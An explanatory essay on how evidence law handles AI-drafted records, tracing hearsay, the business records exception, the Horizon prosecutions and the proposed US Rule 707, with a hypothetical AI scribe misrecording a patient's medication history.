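# AI-Generated Statements in Medical, Legal and Corporate Records: When to Trust, Mark or Exclude Them

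## When the law trusts a written record

AI systems now write the first draft of many documents that institutions keep, including clinical notes, police reports, court papers, minutes of meetings and logs of the systems' own work. A person usually signs or files the draft, which then serves as an authoritative record, a document that others rely on without checking it again. Such a record consists largely of assertions, which are statements that can be true or false. Courts have long had to decide when they may believe a written assertion without questioning the person who made it. The law of evidence preserves their answers and the reasons they gave, all of which concerned people.

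Suppose a clinic uses an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. At a visit on 20 May, a patient tells the nurse that her cardiologist had wanted her off her blood thinner by 3 May. She does not say that she stopped taking it, and she has not. The software drafts the line "patient stopped the blood thinner on 3 May", and the nurse signs the note. A year later, a surgeon reads the line and operates without pausing the medication, and the patient bleeds badly. She sues, and the surgeon's lawyers want the jury to see the note.

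### What hearsay is and why courts distrust it

The obstacle is the rule against hearsay. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, as amended to December 2024, define hearsay as a statement that the declarant (the person who made it) does not make while testifying at the current trial, and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. If the lawyers use the note only to explain why the surgeon acted as he did, it is not hearsay, because the explanation holds whether or not the patient had stopped the drug. The note is hearsay if they use it to prove that she had stopped and if the nurse's signature makes the nurse its declarant.

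The Advisory Committee that drafted the federal rules explained the grounds for distrust in notes reprinted in the U.S. Code (2021). Testimony depends on what a witness perceived, how well the witness remembers it and how accurately the witness recounts it. To encourage care on each count and expose mistakes, Anglo-American courts have witnesses speak under oath, in front of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination. A written record has none of these safeguards. A lawyer can ask the nurse, "Did she tell you she had stopped, or that someone wanted her to?" and watch the nurse hesitate, but can't question the nurse's note.

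The Committee conceded that the oath has probably lost some of its force, and it described the faith in cross-examination as a "belief, or perhaps hope". It also did not want to exclude every statement that lacked these safeguards, because some out-of-court evidence is better than live testimony, and courts must often choose between imperfect evidence and none. The Committee considered abolishing the hearsay rule. It also considered letting judges weigh each item on its merits, but decided this would leave too much to discretion and make rulings hard to predict. It kept the common law's general ban on hearsay, with exceptions for circumstances that seem to guarantee some trustworthiness.

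A hearsay exception excuses the declarant from coming to court, but the Committee added that the declarant must still have known the fact at first hand. This requirement causes most of the difficulty with AI-drafted text.

### The business records exception

The exception for routine records bears most directly on AI-drafted text, because clinics, police departments and companies produce such text routinely. New York courts first let shopkeepers prove a customer's debt from their own books in 1815, in *Vosburgh v. Thayer*. The shopkeeper had to show that he dealt regularly with the customer, kept honest books, had delivered some of the goods, and had no clerk. Hubbs (1930), in *Johnson v. Lutz*, a decision of New York's highest court, described how badly that test suited modern firms, where dozens of employees might work on one account. In 1927 a research committee of the Commonwealth Fund,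 a foundation, proposed a model statute to replace the test. New York enacted the text in 1928, and Congress followed in 1936.

To explain the reform, Hubbs quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who saw no sense in judges rejecting records that all of commerce treats as safe and urged them to "cease to be pedantic". Courts relied on ledgers because merchants did, and merchants relied on them because, according to the treatise section *Business Records*, most businesses cannot operate for long without accurate records. This argument works only if the business has its own reasons to trust its records. If a clinic trusted its notes because courts admit them, the argument would be circular.

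Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) now states the hearsay exception for business records. The Advisory Committee's notes, in the U.S. Code, list possible reasons why these records are unusually reliable: systematic checking, habits of precision formed by regular work, the business's experience of relying on the records, and an employee's duty to keep them accurate as part of a continuing job. Each condition in the rule protects one or more of these sources of reliability or guards against one of the dangers of hearsay.

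**Timing.** Someone must make the record at or near the time of the event, which largely removes the risk of failing memory. *Business Records* explains that the timeliness of a computer record depends on when the data were entered, so a pharmacy claim that a clerk keyed in the same week is timely even if a lawyer prints it years later. An AI-generated summary of old entries is harder to classify because it draws on old data, as a printout does, but its sentences are new.

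**Knowledge.** The record must come from someone with knowledge of the matter, or from information that such a person passed on. Someone at the start of the chain must have seen, heard or done the thing recorded. Congress meant the courts to apply this condition generously. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that a party need not produce or even identify that person, so long as the organisation regularly based such records on reports from people who knew. For a computer printout, the committee thought a report from the company's programmer or another person who knew the record system would be enough. It was writing in the 1970s, about computers that stored and sorted what employees had typed in.

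**Regular activity and regular practice.** The organisation must keep the record in the course of an activity that it conducts regularly, and making that kind of record must also be a regular practice. Running a hospital is a regular activity, but a memo that one of its doctors writes once, about a single quarrel, does not meet the second condition. The House of Representatives insisted on that condition as a further assurance of trustworthiness. The theory is that people take more care with records they make repeatedly, and that a document made outside a recording system does not go through the system's checks.

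**The custodian of the records**, or another qualified witness, must show that the record meets the conditions described so far. The common law required a party to call everyone who helped gather and record the information, or to explain their absence, which the Advisory Committee called "burdensome and crippling". Now one witness who understands the system is enough, even if that witness did not see the event or the entry being made. Since 2000, a written certificate can replace the testimony if the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect.

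A court will still exclude a record that meets every other condition if the opponent shows that its source, or the method or circumstances of its preparation, indicate a lack of trustworthiness. Courts disagreed about who carried this burden until a 2014 amendment put it on the opponent, on the ground that meeting the other conditions is enough to presume a record reliable. The opponent does not always need evidence and can argue, for example, that a company wrote a self-serving record with a lawsuit in mind.

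### Where the exception stops

*Johnson v. Lutz* applied the knowledge condition. A motorcyclist died in a collision with a truck, and the truck's owners offered a policeman's accident report in their defence. The policeman had arrived after the crash and written down what people at the scene told him. Nobody knew whether those people had seen the crash or were repeating what others had said. New York's statute provided that a record-maker's lack of personal knowledge should affect only the record's weight, which seemed to favour admitting the report. But Judge Hubbs interpreted the statute by its purpose, which was to spare businesses from calling every clerk to testify. Clerks have a duty to report accurately to one another. Because bystanders have no such duty, the court held that the trial judge had rightly excluded the report.

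The policeman's careful recording made no difference. The Advisory Committee wrote in its notes that "an essential link is broken" if the supplier of the information is not acting in the regular course of business. Wigmore disagreed with the decision, but most courts followed it, and the drafters of Rule 803(6) cited it as the leading case. The New York Appellate Digest (2015) reports that an appellate court still applied the same test, under which a police accident report is admissible if it rests on the officer's own observations or if the informant had a business duty to relate the facts.

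The principle also applies to medical records. In *Geroeami v. Fancy Fruit Produce*, a genuine hospital record, written by a doctor in the ordinary way, presented the plaintiff's intoxication as a medical fact. The doctor testified that the plaintiff had not been drunk, and that the reference came from "some bystander" who claimed to have brought the man in and whom the doctor could not identify. The New York appellate court, citing *Johnson v. Lutz*, held that the business records statute did not justify admitting that part of the history.

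*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) concerns the motive for making a record. Two days after a collision at a grade crossing, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a representative of a state commission. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as evidence. According to the Second Circuit's *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), the ruling under appeal, the railroad also offered to prove that it regularly took such statements. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that the statement was not made "in the regular course" of business, because the railroad's business was running trains. The Advisory Committee summed up the decision by noting that the report was for use "in litigating, not railroading".

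How much weight to give motive remained in dispute. The appeals court had described the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent", and a dissenting judge, Charles Clark, replied that the same test would exclude nearly all grocers' account books. The Advisory Committee gave up looking for a formula and left such cases to the trustworthiness clause. The main lesson left from *Palmer* is that an organisation cannot make a document reliable by producing many like it.

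Records often contain statements within statements, and Rule 805 requires each layer to satisfy its own hearsay exception. The Committee's example is a hospital record that gives a patient's age as reported by his wife. The hospital's entry qualifies as a business record, but the wife had no business duty, so her statement needs a separate exception. Rule 803(4), which covers statements made for medical diagnosis or treatment, can provide one. Patients have a strong motive to tell the truth about matters that affect their treatment. According to the Committee, a patient's statement that a car struck him would ordinarily qualify, but his statement that the car ran a red light would not, because the colour of the light has no bearing on treatment.

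Police reports face a further restriction in criminal trials. Rule 803(8) admits many public records on the assumption that officials do their duty, but in criminal cases it excludes matters observed by law-enforcement personnel. The House added this exclusion, apparently because officers and suspects meet as adversaries, which makes officers' observations less reliable than those of other officials. The Senate would have admitted a report when the officer was dead, ill or out of reach, but the final bill did not include this exception. The same rule bars prosecutors from using the findings of an official investigation against a defendant, because the Advisory Committee was concerned about the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses.

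### Machines as sources

All of this assumes a human declarant. Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion, and courts have generally concluded that output a machine produces by itself is not hearsay. A post on the advocacy blog of Pace University's law school gives breathalyser readings, GPS tracks and automated security logs as the uncontroversial cases.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the idea to software in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border agents had arrested a man who said he had been in Mexico at the time. The prosecution offered a Google Earth satellite image with a digital pin labelled with GPS coordinates. The court reasoned that the image, like a photograph, contained no assertion. The pin and its label did contain an assertion about a location, which would have been hearsay if a person had placed the pin by hand. But the program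 had placed it automatically after someone typed in the coordinates, so the assertion was not made by a person. The court acknowledged that machines malfunction and that people tamper with them, but it left those concerns to the rules of authentication.

Andrea Roth, a law professor, challenged this reassuring view in "Machine Testimony" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2017). The hearsay rule exists because a listener may draw a false conclusion from a human source who is insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken. Roth argued that machines have counterparts to these failings. A program's design can make it produce falsehoods, even without malice. Its output can be imprecise, and human errors in programming, data entry or operation can lead it to misanalyse an event. A court that uses the output to prove the truth of what it conveys depends on the machine's credibility much as it would depend on a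 witness's. Since nobody can put a machine under oath, Roth proposed safeguards suited to machines, such as access to the software before trial and the chance to test it, rather than treating their output as hearsay.

The definition in Rule 801 treats a breathalyser and a text generator alike because neither is a person, but the two are far apart on Roth's scale of risk. A breathalyser measures one quantity, and a technician can calibrate it against a known sample. An AI scribe turns an open-ended conversation into sentences, and its output depends on what it keeps and how it words it. It can introduce a fabrication (content that nothing in its source supports) or an omission (leaving out something material).

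Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, reached the same conclusion for a different reason. The hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, according to the report, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is a sound explanation of why the remedy does not fit, but it gives no reason to trust the output. The committee did not treat it as a reason for trust, and has drafted a separate reliability test for AI evidence, proposed Rule 707, which remains under study.

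### Authentication and reliability

When the hearsay rule does not exclude a record, its proponent must still authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim it is. The threshold is low, since Rule 901 requires only enough evidence to support such a finding. The standard for a hearsay exception is stricter, because the judge must find that its conditions are more likely than not met. Rule 902(13), added in 2017, lets a qualified person authenticate the output of an electronic system by certificate, with no live witness. According to the accompanying note in the U.S. Code, a certificate for a spreadsheet establishes "only that the output came from the computer", and the opponent can still object that the information is unreliable.

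Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate an item with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Accuracy is a question of reliability, and the law scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for the provision's repeal because it sits among rules about authenticity. The *Texas Law Review* essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) identified nineteen federal opinions on the provision between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had relied on the provision in only two of them. Several courts treated authenticity and reliability as one question. One, following the Ninth Circuit, said that a party offering Google Earth images had to establish the program's "reliability and accuracy", which is far more than showing that the screenshots came from Google Earth. Another refused to admit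 spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale because the government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or how reliable it was.

So some courtrooms provide the protection that the *Lizarraga-Tirado* court expected from authentication, while others provide little of it. Nineteen opinions are a small sample, and judges admit much evidence without writing about it. AI scribes also raise a problem that no certificate can solve, because evidence that a system is accurate on average reveals little about any one sentence. A scale that is accurate to the gram will also weigh the next parcel correctly, but a scribe that records most visits faithfully may still have changed this patient's "wanted me off it" to "stopped".

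### The blood-thinner note, condition by condition

The clinic can easily authenticate its note, because the line is in the patient's chart and the system's log shows that the nurse's account signed it. It is less clear that the note meets every condition of Rule 803(6).

| Condition | What supports the note | What fails or stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Made near the time | The software drafted the line within minutes of the visit | The visit was on 20 May, and the supposed event on 3 May |
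| From someone with knowledge | The patient knew whether she had stopped; the nurse heard her speak | Neither of them composed the sentence, and neither had said it |
| Regular activity | The clinic keeps notes on every patient | Nothing |
| Regular practice | The clinic drafts all its notes this way | Routine use of software need not produce habits of precision |
| Custodian | A records manager can explain storage, access and signing | The manager may not know how the software turns speech into a note |
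| No showing of untrustworthiness | The burden lies on the patient | She may need the recording to meet it |

Knowledge is the difficult requirement, and Rule 805 helps by treating each layer of the record separately. The innermost layer, what the patient told the nurse, is easy to admit. The patient is now the opposing party, so her words are not hearsay when the defence uses them against her, and as medical history they would probably fall under Rule 803(4) anyway. But these rules cover only what she said, and she never said that she had stopped. The next layer is the software's draft. Software is not a declarant, so the draft is not hearsay and does not need an exception. The mistake entered in this draft, the only layer that the hearsay rule does not cover.

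The nurse is the first person who could be said to have asserted that the patient stopped the drug. Whether the nurse did so depends on what the signature means. In law, a person adopts a text by taking responsibility for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The Senate Judiciary Committee discussed adoption under Rule 803(5), which covers a witness's own record of matters since forgotten. It said that a witness who did not prepare a report but "examined it and found it accurate" has adopted it. Under that rule, the witness must also have done so while the matter was fresh, and the record must accurately reflect what the witness knew.

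A nurse who took part in the conversation, read the line that afternoon and thought it correct has adopted it in this sense. The assertion is still false, but it is now an ordinary human error, and a lawyer can question the nurse about it. A nurse who was present but signed a batch of notes unread knew what was said but did not use that knowledge to check the text. A nurse who was in another room could not find the error even by reading the draft carefully, because nothing in the draft shows that it differs from what the patient said. That nurse would have to check it against the recording or transcript from which the software worked. Without that check, the nurse resembles the policeman in *Johnson v. Lutz*, although the policeman at least heard the bystanders himself.

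The clinic's lawyers can reasonably compare the software to a secretary. Employers have always dictated to secretaries, and the Senate committee expressly accepted that several people may share in making a record. If a nurse dictates "patient stopped the blood thinner on 3 May", it hardly matters whether a secretary or a program types it. The comparison is weaker when the software turns a conversation into a statement of what was established, without anyone dictating it. A human secretary who did that would be exercising judgement under a duty to the employer, and a court could call the secretary as a witness.

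The wording of Rule 803(6) leaves the question open. It requires a record made "by—or from information transmitted by—someone with knowledge", and a judge could hold that the patient and the nurse transmitted the information in the note through a microphone. The software's mistake would then be an issue under the trustworthiness clause, and the patient, as the opponent, would have to show that the "method" of preparation was untrustworthy. General evidence of how often AI scribes err would help her somewhat. The recording would help her far more, and if the clinic has deleted it, she may be unable to rebut the presumption of reliability.

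### Marking, admitting and quarantining

Like the surgeon, most readers of a medical chart, a police file or a set of minutes have no judge to consult, so the institution that keeps the record has to decide beforehand how to treat AI-written text. It has three options.

Marking a passage means labelling it with who or what wrote it, when, and from what source. The clinic might label the line as the scribe's draft from the visit of 20 May, link to the recording, and note whether the nurse had compared the two. Admitting means accepting the text into the authoritative record, so that later readers may rely on it as they would on any other entry. Quarantining means keeping the text out of the authoritative record, or barring its use as evidence or training data, until someone has checked it. The clinic might hold every AI-drafted medication change in a separate queue and update the drug list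 only after a clinician has confirmed the change with the patient.

An institution can combine these approaches. It can admit a passage and mark it, or quarantine one line of a note and admit the rest, much as the court in *Geroeami* objected to one part of a hospital record. The federal rules also contain compromises. Under Rule 803(5), a party may read an adopted record aloud to the jury, but only the other side may offer it as an exhibit. This lets the jurors hear the record without taking it into the jury room.

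Admission also means less in court than in a clinic. The Advisory Committee observed in a 2019 note that when a judge admits hearsay under an exception, the jury may consider the statement but need not assume it is true. Opposing counsel can attack it as well. A surgeon who reads a chart entry the evening before an operation hears no such challenge and is likely to take the entry as settled. An institution therefore has reason to demand more than a court would before it admits a text, at least where an error could injure someone.

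Quarantine can also do harm. The Committee refused to exclude all hearsay because the alternative to imperfect evidence is often no evidence, and the same is true on a hospital ward. If the patient had really stopped her blood thinner and the correct line had been left unchecked in a queue, the next doctor would have treated her from an outdated drug list.

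## Who must prove that a computer's output is reliable

If the patient in the blood-thinner case goes to trial, she will probably have to show that her clinic's note is untrustworthy, although the clinic controls the software, its logs and the recording. The party with the burden of proof loses if there isn't enough evidence to decide the question. One side usually holds most of the evidence about a machine's output, so who bears the burden can decide a case before anyone examines the machine.

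In 2000, English criminal courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless someone gave them a reason to doubt it. By contrast, a committee of American judges and lawyers proposed in 2025 that a party offering certain machine output without an expert should first have to prove it reliable.

### Section 69 and its repeal

England had earlier put the burden on the party offering the output. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a statement in a computer-produced document unless that party showed there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that misuse of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

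The courts required little proof that a computer's output was reliable. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked could vouch for the till rolls. Such a witness can report that the tills gave no trouble, but cannot notice an error that produces a plausible total.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It thought the section missed the main causes of inaccuracy, since most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from wrong data being typed in. It also pointed out that a person who receives a printout from another organisation's computer may be unable to prove anything about that computer, and that networks were making this harder.

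Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from April 2000, without replacing it. Courts fell back on an old common-law presumption that a mechanical instrument was in working order, which they had applied to traffic lights and speedometers. A defendant can rebut the presumption with some evidence of a malfunction, and the prosecution then has to prove that the computer was working. The defendant's burden is light in theory, but a defendant can only meet it by finding out what went wrong inside the machine.

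### The Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of those branches, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. When Horizon showed that a branch should have held more cash than it did, the Post Office often treated the difference as theft or false accounting. It brought about 700 prosecutions itself between 1999 and 2015.

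Some defendants challenged Horizon. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had a computer expert on her side at her trial in 2010 but still went to prison. The High Court examined the system properly only in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

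The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and failed to investigate or disclose them. The Post Office had treated a figure from an unreliable system as a real loss and left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

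How far the presumption caused this is debatable. Prosecutors already had to disclose material that might help the defence, and if the Post Office had done so, defendants could have rebutted the presumption. Section 69, as the House of Lords had interpreted it, might not have protected them either, because a manager could have testified sincerely that Horizon seemed to work. Still, the presumption made concealment effective. It also gives prosecutors a reason not to check a system's fault records, which they would have to do if they had to prove that the system was sound.

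Horizon also undermined the Law Commission's assumption that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by data entry mistakes. Its bugs produced wrong balances that looked normal, much as an AI scribe can produce a normal-looking sentence that nobody spoke.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence. The ministry distinguished this from material that a device captures or records, such as text messages and photographs, because requiring proof of reliability for every screenshot would overburden the courts. An AI-drafted statement would seem to count as software-generated. The call closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the presumption.

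### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to close

American federal courts already test machine output strictly when an expert relies on it. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert must show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable, and the judge also examines the program behind it. The party can avoid that examination by submitting the output without an expert.

Furman's report describes two ways to offer a computer's output as evidence, neither of which is clearly covered by Rule 702. A party can offer the output directly, with a certificate that authenticates it, or through a lay witness, such as someone who ran a facial recognition search but only "pressed the button". The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that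 ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began studying AI in 2023. According to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, Judge Richard Sullivan, a committee member, became more confident that machine learning needed its own rule because soon nobody might be able to testify about how a machine learns. He added that such a machine might be reliable, but a court could not put it through the usual tests for experts.

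In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to seek public comment on a proposed Rule 707. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), written for the body that oversees all the federal rules committees, recommended publication. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702(a) to (d) if the same evidence from a human witness would have to. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

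The proposed rule was published in August 2025, and the committee held two hearings in January 2026. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, the committee had received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) gives a total of more than 70 comments. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to recommend no action for the time being and chose a redraft to study further.

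### The redraft, clause by clause

Clause (a) of the redraft lists **the four reliability tests**, whereas the 2025 text only referred to Rule 702. The party offering the evidence must establish that it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. The standard is again "more likely than not".

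The committee's draft note suggests that a judge applying these tests could ask whether the training data represented the population in the case, and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge could also ask which records the system keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and how much the opponent has learned about how it works. A sub-postmaster's lawyer would have wanted most of the same information.

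Nobody can fully explain how some AI systems reach their results. The committee believes a judge should usually exclude output from a process that nobody can explain. But the party offering the output can overcome this problem by having an expert describe how the system was trained and producing validation studies that show a low error rate.

Clause (b) ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof of the data, the methods and their application. The committee also considered two stricter versions. One always required an expert to lay the foundation. The other also required the expert to appear at trial, which would have made the new rule almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the version that allows other proof, partly because good validation studies may one day make an expert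 unnecessary.

Andrea Roth, the law professor who had criticised the courts' faith in machine sources, noticed that the clause refers to *providing* an expert and took this to mean that a written statement could be enough, as it sometimes is in pretrial hearings on expert evidence. The jury might then see the AI's conclusion without seeing the expert. The committee recognised that the opponent would have nobody to cross-examine, and suggested that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

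Clause (c) requires a party that plans to offer AI evidence to notify the other side early enough to give it a fair chance to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, since a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be needed.

Clause (d) makes an exception through **judicial notice**. Rule 201 lets a judge accept facts without proof when nobody could reasonably dispute them, and courts already do this with distances from Google Maps. The Department of Justice objected that judicial notice is too subjective to protect accepted technologies. Roth expected some disagreement at first before judges settled on which technologies qualify.

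Clause (e) takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. The definition covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It replaced the phrase "machine-generated", and the change also removed the exemption for simple instruments.

### The case against the rule

The most damaging complaint about the 2025 text was that it covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, asked what "machine" meant and noted that "machine-generated evidence", read literally, includes a computer printout. Most commenters agreed that the term was too broad. In response, the redraft covers only AI, so it excludes emails, faxes and plain copies of a phone's contents.

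Roth had proposed the phrase "computer-generated conclusions", which she thought would identify the relevant evidence more precisely, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her phrase has an advantage over the committee's because it depends on what the output is used for, not on the technology inside. For example, when police use Cellebrite to extract data from a phone, a copy of the messages is not a conclusion, but a finding that one of the contacts is the key figure in a conspiracy is one, whether or not the program that made it counts as AI. Horizon would almost certainly fall outside the redraft, since it added up transactions and did not predict, recommend or decide anything. The Department of Justice raised a related worry about products that mix AI with other technology.

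Opponents also argued that the rule was premature. The legal news site *Above the Law* called the subject "a problem that's not a problem" and noted that class-action lawyers and companies' in-house lawyers, who rarely object together, had both opposed the rule. The Justice Department's representative told the committee that the problem of AI evidence offered without an expert had not yet arisen in court.

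The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed and said it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She was concerned about generative AI doing analysis that an expert would normally do, for instance when someone feeds the contents of a phone into a tool that looks for patterns and infers relationships.

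These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Justice Department offers much of the evidence that the rule would restrict, while defenders see what prosecutors offer against their clients, so each side has a stake in how it describes the practice. The lack of reported rulings also proves little when the existing rules give lawyers no clear ground to object. But the defenders' examples do not show how common the practice is, and a committee that writes rules for every federal trial has some reason to want more evidence.

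Others thought the existing rules were enough. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant because the rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis. They do when an expert testifies, but Rule 707 addresses only cases in which a party offers the computer's output without an expert. The Justice Department relied instead on Rule 611, which gives judges general control over how parties present evidence. A judge could use that power to require an expert, but another judge could decline to, and the opposing party would have no definite standard to invoke.

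The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably defeat its own purpose by encouraging parties to offer unreliable evidence, since a rule on how to admit AI output without an expert can look like an invitation to try. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this." She is right about current law, but a written procedure might still tempt lawyers who had not thought of doing without an expert. The redraft removes most of that temptation by requiring an expert in ordinary cases.

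Cost is a harder objection to answer. Commenters on the 2025 draft predicted a great deal of side litigation, and an expert who can explain an AI system would probably be expensive. A tenant might use an AI tool to find overcharges in six years of service bills. If the tenant wants the court to rely on the tool's conclusions, the redraft ordinarily requires an expert, whose fee might exceed the overcharge, while the landlord's company can pay for one. The exception for other proof could help, because many litigants can use the same independent validation study, but it applies only in exceptional circumstances.

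The redraft helps a poor defendant when a prosecutor offers a facial recognition match, because the government must pay to show that the match is reliable. Without the rule, the defendant may have to find an expert to challenge a system that the defence has never seen. Whether the rule hurts people with little money therefore depends on which side offers the AI evidence, and in criminal cases that is usually the state. The redraft does not treat the two situations differently, although a rule could, for example by letting small civil claims rely more freely on published tests.

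A witness at the January hearing objected that Rule 702 uses "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and wanted standards written for models and algorithms (the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing*, 2026). The committee answered that parties often present AI output through an expert, so separate standards would subject the same output to two different tests in one trial.

### The October meeting

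The committee set aside part of its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 for a conference with technologists and practising lawyers. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and a companion draft on deepfakes were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

The proposal seems unlikely to be adopted soon. An undated Law360 report, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid worries about burdens on litigators, the pace of technology and the definition of AI. That falls short of abandoning it, but the redraft has not become law. A deepfake rule published in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028, so a draft published a year later would presumably not take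 effect until the end of 2029.

### Two artworks

The committee's usual example is a program that compares two works of art. Law360's *AI-Generated Evidence Rule Making Way To Public Comment* (2025) applies the example to copyright litigation, where the court must decide whether the works are substantially similar. For instance, a painter might sue a poster company for copying a picture of a harbour. The painter's assistant uploads both images to an AI program, which gives a similarity score of 91 per cent, and the painter wants the assistant to tell the jury the score.

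The redraft clearly applies because the program is AI, the assistant is not an expert, and an image analyst who gave the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702. The painter must therefore prove that the score is reliable.

It is hard to show that a score would help the jurors, because they can look at both pictures themselves and some copyright tests depend on how an ordinary observer would see them. The score might add little except an air of precision. The facts and data could also be poor, for example if the assistant photographed the painting at an angle or if the program was trained mostly on photographs.

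The method needs validation on the kind of comparison in dispute. A program might have a very low error rate on a test set made up mostly of obviously different pairs, such as a seascape and a portrait, but such pairs don't lead to lawsuits. The painter needs evidence that the program can distinguish a copy from an independent picture of the same harbour, which is much harder. Even then, a high score is evidence of resemblance, not copying, because both artists may have stood on the same quay. Using the score to prove copying would be what the committee calls "function creep", the use of a process for something it was not intended to do.

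An expert would have to explain all this, and notice would give the poster company time to run its own test, perhaps by putting a dozen older paintings of the harbour through the program. If several of them also scored 91 per cent, the painter's evidence would prove very little. In this case the rule works as its drafters wanted, because the party that chose to use the machine has to test it first.

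### A note with a doctor's signature

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a note after a consultation and a doctor signs it. The note includes the lines "patient reports three weeks of chest pain" and "pain consistent with unstable angina" (a dangerous heart condition). At a later trial, the doctor is unavailable, and the hospital offers the note as evidence through its records manager.

The definition of AI probably covers the scribe, although a lawyer could dispute this. Software that selects and rewords what people said does not obviously make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", even if the language model inside it works by predicting words. The manager is not a medical expert, so the hospital is offering the note without one. The remaining condition, that the evidence would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness gave it, matters most.

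Rule 707 does not apply to the line about chest pain, however often the scribe invents symptoms, because anyone in the room could testify to what the patient said without any expertise. The same goes for "patient stopped the blood thinner on 3 May". A rule about unreliable AI would therefore not cover an AI's mistake about an ordinary fact.

The line about angina is a medical opinion, and here the answer depends on whether the doctor or the scribe reached it. If the doctor made the diagnosis and said it aloud, the scribe only recorded a human conclusion, and Rule 707 has little relevance. If the scribe inferred the diagnosis from the symptoms and the doctor signed the note without reading it, the conclusion is effectively the AI's. The redraft does not specify the signature's effect in that case. The hospital would argue that the doctor adopted the diagnosis and that the business records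 exception covers it. The patient could respond with the committee's own reasoning that a party should not escape Rule 702 by presenting AI output through a witness who cannot vouch for it. The patient's argument seems stronger if the doctor did not read the note, but the patient would have to prove that first.

The note also fits neither of the two problems into which the committee divided its work on AI. One is output that everyone acknowledges to be AI's, which Rule 707 addresses. The other is deepfakes, for which the committee has a working draft of Rule 901(c). Under that draft, a party who alleges a deepfake would have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication before the other side had to prove the item more likely than not authentic.

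The draft covers text as well as video, but only items that are not what they appear to be. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, explained that it would not apply to AI-generated images that the government concedes are fabricated, because nobody would be offering them as genuine. The signed note is also what the hospital says it is, a note from its files with the doctor's real signature, so it is authentic even if it contains an invented sentence.

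Even for forgeries, the committee doubted that it needed to act yet. Of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge, although 82 per cent of the others said they would want some initial showing before considering one. The Justice Department's representative asked how anyone could make that showing if the fakes were undetectable. Capra answered that circumstances can reveal a fake, such as the device it came from or the genuine files around it. The question of detection has become more pressing since then. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports warnings about the problem from OpenAI and Meta.

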